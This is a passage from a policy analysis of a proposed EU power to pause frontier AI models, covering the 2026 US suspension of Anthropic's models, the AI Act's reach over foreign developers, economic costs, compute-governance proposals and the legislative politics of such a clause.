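Critics may object that temporary powers tend to become permanent. EASA's "interim" order lasted 22 months, though that was reasonable while nobody had shown that the aircraft was safe. The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks but may have changed more. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would now have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Yet an executive order from earlier that month had expressly stated that it did not authorise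 mandatory licensing.

An expiry date on each order does not prevent this, because companies may start asking for permission once they have seen a rival ordered to pause. A company with a dangerous new model should talk to officials before launching it, but it should not have to guess what they want or agree to a secret delay. The law should require the Commission to publish every pause order and every informal request to delay a model, with sensitive details removed. The clause could also expire after, say, four years unless Parliament and the Council voted to keep it.

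### Uncertainty for companies and their customers

A pause power makes business less predictable, since a product that complies with every rule could become unavailable overnight. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the loss of Fable 5 as deeply jarring for developers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says companies now need to consider whether to check the nationality of their AI users. European companies that depend on American models would face uncertainty from two governments.

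Much of the uncertainty in June arose because officials improvised, leaving companies with no published conditions for a stop, no written evidence to answer and no timetable for a restart. A clause that provides for these would reduce such uncertainty, but it would create a new risk where officials previously had no power to act. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, although this costs money and helps little if the same flaw affects both. A company harmed by an unlawful order can claim damages from the EU only if the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious.

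The harm grows when a pause covers a whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the government then issued a second ban with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs, though the spill probably caused some of the damage. This case is a good reason to require separate evidence about each model. Legislators should also stop the Commission from reissuing an annulled order without new evidence.

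### Progress saved up during a pause

The remaining objection is the overhang mentioned earlier, the progress that builds up during a pause and is released all at once afterwards. Its size depends on what the order stops. If the order blocks a release but lets research continue, the company may follow a six-month pause by releasing a model with six months of further improvements. Stopping a training run allows less progress to build up, but the company can still make up some of the lost time. Suppose it has 60 days of training left when a 60-day pause begins, and it doubles its number of chips during the pause. It then finishes the run in 30 days, so the pause delays the model by 30 days instead of 60.

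This objection applies much less to an order to repair one function, since the order is meant to get a filter fixed and doesn't affect the rest of the company's work. For broader pauses, the restart tests should apply to whatever model the company wants to launch, including any improvements made during the pause. Access can also return in stages, as it did with Mythos 5, starting with a few organisations that can report problems. If a newer model fails the tests, the company could still put the repaired older one back on sale.

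## Applying a pause to companies outside Europe

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and most of their strongest competitors are Chinese. If the Commission paused one of their models, Europeans might lose access to it while its developer kept improving it. This is the strongest practical objection to an EU pause clause, and its force depends on what the clause is meant to prevent.

Halting sales in Europe works well against dangers that come from using a model there, such as wrong drug doses in a hospital. It does much less to stop a criminal abroad from using the model to attack that hospital, and it may deprive the hospital's security staff of a useful tool. It cannot prevent an accident during testing in California.

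### Reactions to the September speech

Von der Leyen promised in a speech to help the industry pace frontier AI development. Within a day, sceptics were pointing out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), which reported a mixed response from MEPs. The debate after the speech was heated, but it also covered the economy, security, climate and social media, according to the European Parliament's *Az EP megvitatta az Unió helyzetét* (2026).

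Axel Voss thought the speech did too little on digital matters and complained that the Commission had neglected AI liability, the rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Uuk notes that other MEPs have proposed adding such rules to the Act. Liability rules can apply to a foreign company without stopping its model. From 9 December 2026 the EU's new product liability rules cover software, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue its importer or authorised representative instead. But a damages claim comes after the harm, so it cannot replace a pause in an emergency.

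Von der Leyen had answered the sceptics in the speech by arguing that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. In *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

Her argument about economic value does not address the sceptics' point about control, because a factory in Stuttgart can profit from an American model without anyone in Europe having a say in how its developer trains the next one. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models but needs enough technical depth to keep its advantages in applying them. Risto Uuk thought Brussels still had no credible answer for what it would do if nobody could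 show that a system remained under human control.

### When the AI Act reaches a foreign company

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. An American laboratory that sells access to a customer in Lyon has the same duties as Mistral, the French developer. If the laboratory offers the model in Europe through its own app, the model also counts as being on the market.

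The Act also covers foreign companies when people use an AI system's output in the EU. For example, it covers a recruiter in India who uses AI to rank candidates for a German employer. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, so a laboratory can avoid the duties for a model by keeping it out of Europe.

The model may still reach the EU through another company. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market but a second company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company counts as the model's provider. A pause order could make that company stop selling, but it might be a small firm that has no access to the training data and cannot repair the model.

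### Using market access to influence training abroad

Training abroad is much harder to control than sales in Europe. The illustrative clause would let the Commission order a company to suspend a training run, but its officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' penalties. The Commission would have to rely on the company's wish to keep doing business in Europe.

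The EU already uses market access this way for medicines. European inspectors visit factories in India and China, and a factory that fails can lose the right to supply the EU. A pause clause could allow a company to sell models in Europe only if it lets inspectors examine its training and suspends a run when the Commission orders it to. The AI Act's preamble applies a weaker version of this idea to copyright. It expects every provider on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if the provider trained its model elsewhere.

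Whether a company would accept such a condition depends on how much the European market is worth to it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, when ChatGPT as a whole had about 800 million weekly users worldwide. That suggests an EU share of about 15 per cent, although the two figures measure different things. In 2024, Meta earned about 23 per cent of its revenue in Europe, and Alphabet earned 29 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Both regions are larger than the EU, and most of the revenue came from advertising.

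Suppose a company has annual sales of €20 billion, including €3 billion (15 per cent) from the EU. If serving European customers costs half of that €3 billion, leaving Europe for a year costs the company €1.5 billion. A 30-day halt to training costs about €144 million at the earlier figure of €4.8 million a day for idle chips, so the company would probably stop. But if the lost month let a rival take a fifth of its worldwide sales, the company would lose a further €2 billion at the same margin and would do better to leave. Market access therefore gives the EU good leverage to enforce inspections and short suspensions, but little to enforce a long halt that rivals ignore.

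Foreign governments can also intervene. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of every flight that took off or landed at a European airport, including the part outside European airspace. American airlines challenged the rule and lost in the EU's Court of Justice. China then barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Airbus said China was holding up orders for its aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. Before the end of the year, the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

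In the airline dispute, the EU gave way even though the law supported its position. A condition on training in California would probably provoke a stronger reaction, since it would affect an industry that the US government considers vital to national security. The airline dispute did help the EU by adding pressure for the global scheme on aviation emissions that governments agreed in 2016.

### When Europeans get a product late

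Companies have already delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe:

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple's objections to the Digital Markets Act |
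| Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |

Development continued in all four cases, which is consistent with the objection. But Google changed Bard before its European launch to give users more information and more choice over their data, so the prospect of European customers was enough to change the product. The Llama case is less encouraging because Meta published the models' weights for the rest of the world, and people in Europe can download them despite the licence condition.

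Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 offers better evidence of how a sudden loss of service harms users. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the output of Italian programmers fell by about half over two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools to bypass internet restrictions.

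*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, covered more than four times as many programmers and found more mixed results. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first figure may therefore not reliably predict how much a pause would reduce productivity. Both studies are also of limited use for 2026, because companies now give whole tasks to AI agents and would have more to rebuild if they lost them. The evidence of workarounds will stay relevant to regulators for longer, because professional criminals can hide their location at least as easily as Italian programmers could.

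### What a pause would cost the European economy

In August von der Leyen told French employers that AI was "one of the most powerful productivity levers that we have" (The National, 2026). She said European businesses were adopting it at a similar pace to American ones and now had to do so on a larger scale. A pause that applied only in Europe would hinder this wider adoption, because a German manufacturer would lose a tool that its American competitor kept.

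Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI would raise European productivity by about 1 per cent over five years, or 0.2 per cent a year. By a rough calculation, a pause that delayed all of those gains by one month would lower output by about 0.017 per cent. The EU's economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so the loss would be about €3 billion if the economy took a full year to catch up.

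This figure is too high for suspending a single model, because customers could use another. In another respect it may be far too low, because the estimate predates the models of 2026. If AI adds ten times as much to productivity as estimated, the same delay would cost €30 billion.

A pause is harder to justify if it applies only in Europe. If delay costs €3 billion, the earlier formula for a model that has failed a test justifies a pause when the possible harm is roughly €20 billion and the pause would prevent half of it. If the model stays on sale everywhere else and a European pause would prevent only a tenth of the harm, that threshold rises to about €100 billion. A major cyberattack could plausibly cause €20 billion in harm, but far fewer dangers could cause €100 billion. The Commission would therefore need either a more serious danger or a reason to think that other governments would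 pause the model too.

European developers also worry that a long suspension might ruin them. Google can rely on its other products while one model is off the market, but Mistral has far less to fall back on. In September 2025, investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, put €1.7 billion into Mistral and valued it at €11.7 billion. The investment was large for a European start-up but small compared with what its American rivals spend.

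The risk to Mistral depends on what triggers a pause. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, the company's 2024 model, took more than 10^25 operations, so a pause based on compute alone could have stopped it even though American laboratories had stronger models. A pause triggered by dangerous abilities would not apply to Mistral unless its models had those abilities. Mistral might even gain customers if an American model were paused.

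If the EU repeatedly paused foreign models but never a European one, the US government would call the clause protectionist. World Trade Organization rules restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers of services, with exceptions for purposes such as public order and health. The Commission's best defence would be to publish a test and apply it to every company, including European ones such as Mistral.

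### Dependence and the June cut-off

In June 2026, a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, showing Europeans that another government could suspend their access to a model. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, responded with a short note, *Dependence Day?* (2026). The council wrote that the "kill switch", long feared as a way to cut Europe off from foreign technology, was no longer hypothetical. It worried that AI was turning from a mass-market product into a scarce resource that a few actors control.

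The council wanted Europe to respond at every stage of production by giving European developers more computing power, attracting engineers from abroad, creating a real European market for AI and doing its own frontier research. It also objected that talk of existential risk was helping to justify restricting access to the most advanced models, which limits competition and makes independent audits harder.

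A single 19-day cut-off is weak evidence that such measures are becoming normal, although later statements by American officials about approving future models support the council's fear. The note can also be used against a pause clause, since the clause would give a second government the power to switch off European customers' tools. But the US government acted in what it considered American security interests and gave Europeans no hearing, whereas the Commission would be protecting Europeans and would have to answer to the European Parliament and the EU courts.

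MEPs from nearly every group had raised the problem of dependence a month earlier, in a debate covered by Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Brando Benifei wanted "equivalent firepower" to Mythos. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, said Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems, and Leïla Chaibi called for investment in companies like Mistral before it was too late. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted Europe to use its market and regulatory power to get access to the model, whatever it took.

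Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who called for an AI defence shield powered by companies like Mistral, had both signed the appeal for red lines the year before. These positions are compatible, since a country can build fighter aircraft and still want a treaty on their use. Building European models would also make a pause clause more effective, because the Commission could inspect and stop a training run on EU territory. But the Commission would then be halting projects that European taxpayers had helped to fund, which governments would find much harder to support than a pause on a Californian company.

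### A narrow clause and the argument from trust

Supporters of a pause clause can reply that it would affect very few firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models at any one time, and most European businesses that use AI do not train models at all. Under a clause that requires specific evidence about one model, a company making software for dentists would notice a pause only if its supplier's model were paused. This is a good answer to the fear of new paperwork but a weaker one to the fear of disruption, because thousands of products can depend on one frontier model.

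At a conference in the autumn, Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that the US government opposed international regulation for the sake of innovation, but said that the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. On this view, a hospital is more likely to adopt AI if it knows that somebody can stop a dangerous model.

The evidence that stricter laws increase trust in AI and its use is mixed. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about 70 per cent of people thought that AI needed regulation, and fewer than half were willing to trust it. But people in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich ones, which makes it hard to argue that stricter laws lead to greater use. Experience with the EU's data protection law is also evidence against the claim. One study of Google's app store found that about a third of apps disappeared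 after the law took effect and launches of new apps fell by half, although some of the lost apps had few users and may have handled data badly. A pause clause could plausibly increase trust, but this benefit is too uncertain to offset a large economic loss.

### The Compute Pause Button

A pause that stopped development as well as European sales would have to cover the United States and China, and each would need to know that the other had stopped. The most detailed plan for this is the "Compute Pause Button", which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It is meant to stop dangerous training by controlling the chips needed for it. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI.

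The plan has four parts:

1. Governments set a limit on training compute. A panel of experts revises it regularly, and lowers it when tests show that developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute.
2. Technical controls in the chips enforce the limit. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless its owner has a valid licence, or work only with an approved group of other chips.
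3. Governments trace advanced chips from the factory to the user through a global register, and sellers check who their customers are.
4. Export controls and production quotas limit how many chips reach the market and who can buy them.

Each part needs rules, a way to enforce them and a way to check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where a legislature sets the rate, employers withhold the money before paying wages, and auditors look for cheating later. They do not assume that the political will or the technology already exists.

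The first thing to test is the limit itself. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. That is a real advantage, but the number has to be low enough to catch dangerous models and high enough for inspectors to enforce. The table shows how long a training run takes to reach various limits, assuming chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed:

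| Limit, in operations | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10^23 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

With a limit of 10^26 operations, inspectors would mainly need to watch sites with 10,000 chips or more, which use as much electricity as a small town and are hard to hide. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, inspectors would have to enforce a limit of 10^24 two years later to stop an equally capable model. A company could reach that lower limit within a month using 1,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. Lowering the limit regularly would keep it accurate but make it steadily harder to enforce. The plan could therefore gain some years, but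 it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

The table also shows why governments could not rely on capping the size of computing clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a cap of 10^20 operations a second from existing proposals, equal to about 100,000 of these chips. A cluster just under that cap could pass 10^25 operations in three days, so somebody has to count the operations the chips perform as well as the number of chips.

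Chip controls would take years to have much effect, because companies already own millions of chips without them. The controls would also have to withstand tampering by owners with money and skill. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware changes are not ready.

The tracing plan is more practical, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that the best factories use, which gives Europe influence over AI development abroad that doesn't depend on European customers. The Dutch government has already refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, which is developing its own chips and machines. Using the same power against the United States would be reckless, because ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, and the US government could block their export.

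Checking what a data centre does is harder than counting its chips. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The company would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of that training to check whether they led to the snapshots. This could reveal a hidden training run without giving the inspectors the whole model. But the method needs trusted chips, and both governments would have to accept it.

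Al Ramiah and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents. These treaties show that rivals can agree to inspections, but compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify. Enriching uranium requires specialised plants and leaves physical traces, whereas data centres have many harmless uses. Countries can also withdraw from treaties. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement would need a plan for a country that withdraws, probably including limits on its supply of chips.

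### Washington, Beijing and the EU's diplomacy

The US government opposes global rules. In September, Trump was largely unreceptive to the technology executives' warnings, while von der Leyen took the opposite view, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026). Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and American officials argue that slowing down could hand China an advantage. The concern about China is serious, because if only one side kept a promise to pause, the other would benefit. That is a good reason for the US not to pause without China, but a poor reason to refuse to negotiate a pause with China, since negotiating is the only way to find out whether Beijing would agree.

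In August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. An EU pause order to an American laboratory could bring the same response, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate even when its evidence is good.

China is publicly more supportive of international institutions, though it has not offered to stop. It signed the declaration on AI risks at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, alongside an action plan that covered safety but also computing infrastructure and wider access to the technology, and set no limit on training. Europeans can reasonably use China's interest in cooperation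 to start talks on verification, but that interest is not evidence that China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

The EU is still pursuing its global pact, but each of the three forums it is using has a drawback:

- The G7 can move fairly quickly, and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, but China is not a member.
- The G20 includes both powers, but the United States holds its presidency in 2026.
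- The UN includes everyone, and in 2025 its General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI. The panel assesses research and cannot give orders, and the United States objected even to that.

The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress may help. According to Uuk, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. That work could realistically lead to domestic safety laws and funding, but the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. A binding agreement before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would require him to change his mind.

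The EU can start work on verification now. It plans to support AI gigafactories, large computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and it could require their operators to test methods for detecting undeclared training runs. Canada and the UK could send their own experts to try to evade detection. If the methods failed, Europe would find out before anyone relied on them in a treaty, and if they worked, American and Chinese negotiators could inspect them.

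## Getting a pause clause through the EU institutions

The EU can pass a pause clause without waiting for a global agreement, which may be years away. The Commission would have to propose the clause, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the text. Only legislation can create the power to order a pause, either by amending the AI Act or through a separate regulation. Delegated acts and a revised Code of Practice are quicker, but they can only adjust duties that companies already have.

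Politics is a bigger obstacle to a pause clause than procedure. The campaign for a pause that succeeded in Brussels in 2025 and 2026 sought to postpone the AI Act's own rules.

### The Commission need not wait for the review

*Article 112* of the AI Act sets a timetable for reviewing the law. Every year, the European Commission must check whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers. By 2 August 2029, it must report on the whole Act, say whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it, and propose amendments "where appropriate".

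The 2028 evaluation is the natural occasion to raise a pause power, since it covers what the AI Office can do. The 2029 report is badly timed because Europeans elect a new Parliament that June and the next Commission is unlikely to take office before the end of the year. A proposal based on that report would probably not appear until 2030.

But the Commission can act before the 2028 deadline. Article 112 also requires it to propose amendments whenever necessary, taking account of developments in technology, and the treaties let it propose a law at any time. It proposed the AI Omnibus more than two and a half years before the deadline.

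Others can press the Commission to propose a clause but cannot compel it to. Parliament can request a proposal by a majority of all its members (361 votes), and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. A million citizens from at least seven countries can make a similar request through a European citizens' initiative.

Once a proposal exists, the time it takes depends mostly on how much the institutions disagree. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, and the Omnibus took eight. The EU adopted its COVID certificate in three months in 2021, and in 2025 it postponed some of its rules on companies' sustainability reports in seven weeks. The postponement is a poor guide to how long a pause clause would take, because legislators only had to agree on new dates. For a pause clause, they would have to agree on what triggers a pause, who decides, and the rules for restarting,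 so 18 months to two years is a reasonable guess even if most governments want one.

### Amending the Act or writing a separate law

An amendment to the AI Act could reuse the Act's definitions, its Scientific Panel and the AI Office. The drawback is that Parliament and the Council can change other parts of the Act during the same process.

A bill can change substantially after the Commission proposes it, as the Omnibus did. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added the ban after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made such images of real women and children around the turn of the year, and it was law by July. A visible scandal can therefore lead lawmakers to add a new prohibition to a bill meant to lighten the rules. But because the text can still change, opponents of a pause clause could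 also demand further exemptions in return for their votes.

Bargaining over a separate regulation would be less likely to touch the AI Act. The regulation could also cover training and internal use directly, without working around the Act's exemption for development. But its drafters would have to choose a legal basis carefully. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the EU's internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the article does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. In 2014 it accepted the same article as the basis for the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to restrict short selling.

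An order to stop selling a model fits Article 114 easily, but an order to stop training one that may never go on sale fits less well. To justify a training order, legislators would need to show that different national rules on training would otherwise disrupt trade. They would also have to leave national security to the member states.

In an emergency, the Council can act much faster under Article 122 of the same treaty, which lets it adopt measures proposed by the Commission, without a vote in Parliament, when the economic situation demands it. In summer 2022, governments used it to agree on cutting gas consumption 16 days after the Commission proposed the law. A wave of AI-driven attacks on banks or power companies might justify a similar temporary measure. But Article 122 would be a poor basis for a permanent power, because it is about economic difficulties and Parliament objects to its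 wide use. In 2025, Parliament sued the Council for adopting a defence loan scheme this way.

### What the quicker routes can change

A delegated act on the compute threshold or the designation criteria could bring more models under the duties to test and report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, keeps the power to adopt such acts in place for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Including time for consultation and objections, a delegated act would take roughly six months to a year.

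A revised Code of Practice could make companies' promises more precise, for example by specifying the test results at which a signatory must hold a model back. Experts drafted the first code in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. A new version would still bind only the companies that sign it. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and make it valid across the EU, but the Omnibus removed that option on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect".

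The table uses the speed of the Omnibus as the best case for legislation and the speed of the AI Act as the worst. It leaves out any delay between a law's adoption and the date it starts to apply.

| Route | Can it create a pause power? | Who must agree | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment proposed in early 2027 | Yes | Parliament and Council | Autumn 2027 to spring 2030 |
| Amendment proposed after the 2028 evaluation | Yes | Parliament and Council | Spring 2029 to late 2031 |
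| Amendment proposed in 2030, after the 2029 report | Yes | Parliament and Council | Late 2030 to 2033 |
| Separate regulation proposed in early 2027 | Yes, including for training if the legal basis holds | Parliament and Council | Probably 2028 to 2030 |
| Emergency regulation under Article 122 | Perhaps, for a single crisis | Council | Within weeks |
| Delegated act | No; it adjusts thresholds and criteria | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Six months to a year |
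| Revised Code of Practice | No; it sharpens voluntary promises | Commission and the companies that sign | About ten months |

### How the campaign to stop the clock succeeded

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act. Kroet and Genovese report that the executives wanted time for companies to apply the rules and for the EU to simplify them. The request covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause.

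More than 50 organisations, including Access Now, the European Consumer Organisation and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, wrote that same month to oppose any delay. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary and argued that simplification should build on "hard-won legal protections, not dismantle them".

That September, Mario Draghi called for a narrower pause than headlines reported. He wanted to pause only the next stage of the rules, for high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, until the drawbacks were better understood. He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what.

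Six days later Yvo Volman, a director at the Commission, told a parliamentary committee that an overall moratorium on the Act was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The Omnibus that the Commission proposed in November delayed only part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, and left those for general-purpose models in force, much as Draghi had asked.

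The European Parliament gave final approval to the delay on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Support was broad but weaker than for the original Act, which passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. The Council approved the law by the end of June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

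Compliance deadlines moved back 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and 12 months for systems built into regulated products. The companies had asked for a two-year delay and for relief on general-purpose models, so they got about half of what they wanted.

### Pausing the wrong thing

Critics of the Omnibus say the EU paused protections for people without pausing the technology. The provider of a program that sorts job applications, for example, now has until December 2027 to meet the Act's duties on data quality and human oversight, even if the program keeps rejecting older women. A company that puts a system on the market before then can keep selling copies without meeting these duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, August 2030.

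The criticism is strong when it concerns job applicants, patients and borrowers, but weaker for the dangers a pause clause addresses, because the duties for the most capable models stayed in place and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule.

Supporters of the delay answer that companies could not sensibly comply with unfinished rules. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means and risk a fine if the authorities disagree.

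According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. In September 2025, most member states also had not made clear which authority would supervise companies.

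Companies were right that this was unfair to them, although standards are voluntary and they could have complied without them. Much of the fault lay with public authorities and standards bodies, and the people the rules were meant to protect suffered the consequences. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, was also dissatisfied with the result and thought the EU had only given itself more time.

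If a pause clause depends on tests that are unfinished when it starts to apply, companies will ask for a delay, as they did in this episode, and they will have a good argument. The AI Office should therefore publish at least a first set of tests before Parliament and the Council vote. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, so this work would start almost from nothing.

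### Who might vote for a clause

A pause clause would need support from the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes von der Leyen's party. Since the 2024 election, the Social Democrats, the liberals of Renew, the Greens and the Left have together held only about 310 of Parliament's 720 seats.

The EPP's recent work on AI has been about lighter rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who negotiated the Omnibus for Parliament, said before a committee vote that bureaucracy and duplicate rules were bad for people and businesses. The EPP Group's *Het voor EU-bedrijven gemakkelijker maken om AI te ontwikkelen en te gebruiken* quotes Axel Voss describing the aim as fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies. Neither statement rules out a pause power aimed at a handful of frontier models. Voss has complained that the Commission is slow on AI, so he might listen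 to a proposal that added no paperwork for ordinary companies. The group would probably reject a broad moratorium immediately.

Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, is a more likely sponsor. He signed the appeal for red lines and spoke at PauseAI's meeting. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, co-chairs Parliament's AI working group with Benifei and negotiated the Omnibus alongside Kokalari. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, the two co-chairs welcomed the Code of Practice in 2025 as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice. This falls short of supporting a pause, though both evidently regard the code as a beginning.

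When MEPs debated Mythos in May, many of their requests were for money and defences. Michał Wawrykiewicz, a Polish EPP member, wanted a European strategy against AI-powered cyber threats. Ana Catarina Mendes, a Portuguese Social Democrat, wanted investment in cybersecurity and cloud computing, as Agence Europe reported. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told The Next Web that Europe still lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives". A pause clause would therefore be more likely to pass if it came with funding for European models.

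The Commission is torn between two aims of EU policy, which Maria Niestadt of Parliament's research service describes as technological excellence and trust. She adds in *Making Europe an AI continent* (2025) that regulation alone cannot make the EU a technological leader. Von der Leyen has argued for both aims. In August 2026 she called AI "an economic and technological battle", The National reported, and three weeks later she wanted to help companies pace frontier AI development. Henna Virkkunen said in June 2025 that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were late, but she now seeks a global pact on AI. She and von der Leyen have so far preferred diplomacy and the existing Act to a new power.

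National governments were among the first to want a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, and that November France and Germany jointly asked to delay the high-risk rules by 12 months. Germany also signed the September 2026 statement in favour of mandatory testing before launch. These positions are compatible, since a government can want fewer duties on a maker of medical software and more checks on a frontier laboratory.

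A law passes the Council if at least 15 of the 27 governments support it and together represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France and Germany have about 34 per cent of the population between them, so they could block a pause clause with the help of two more countries. France and Germany would look closely at who would order a pause, since governments sought to limit the AI Office's powers during the Omnibus talks.

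Even so, governments eventually accepted a stronger AI Office. The EU's text of the Omnibus lets the Office fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to correct an AI system that the Office supervises. National ministers are evidently willing to centralise a power if the law defines its limits. Legislators could extend the same daily penalties to general-purpose models.

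Mistral matters most among European developers. In July 2025 it signed the request for a clock-stop and then the Code of Practice, and it later signed Macron's Paris Call. Its record suggests that it accepts voluntary commitments but would resist a binding order, at least one that a compute threshold alone could trigger.

### Doubts about extreme risks

Many rights groups distrust how advocates of a power to stop harmful AI describe the danger, even though these groups would seem natural supporters of such a power. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an influential paper about the risks of language models argued that the 2023 pause letter focused on imagined future minds and overlooked harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

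Von der Leyen's September speech revived the complaint in Europe. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale", according to Soares and Jahangir. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to weaken digital rules.

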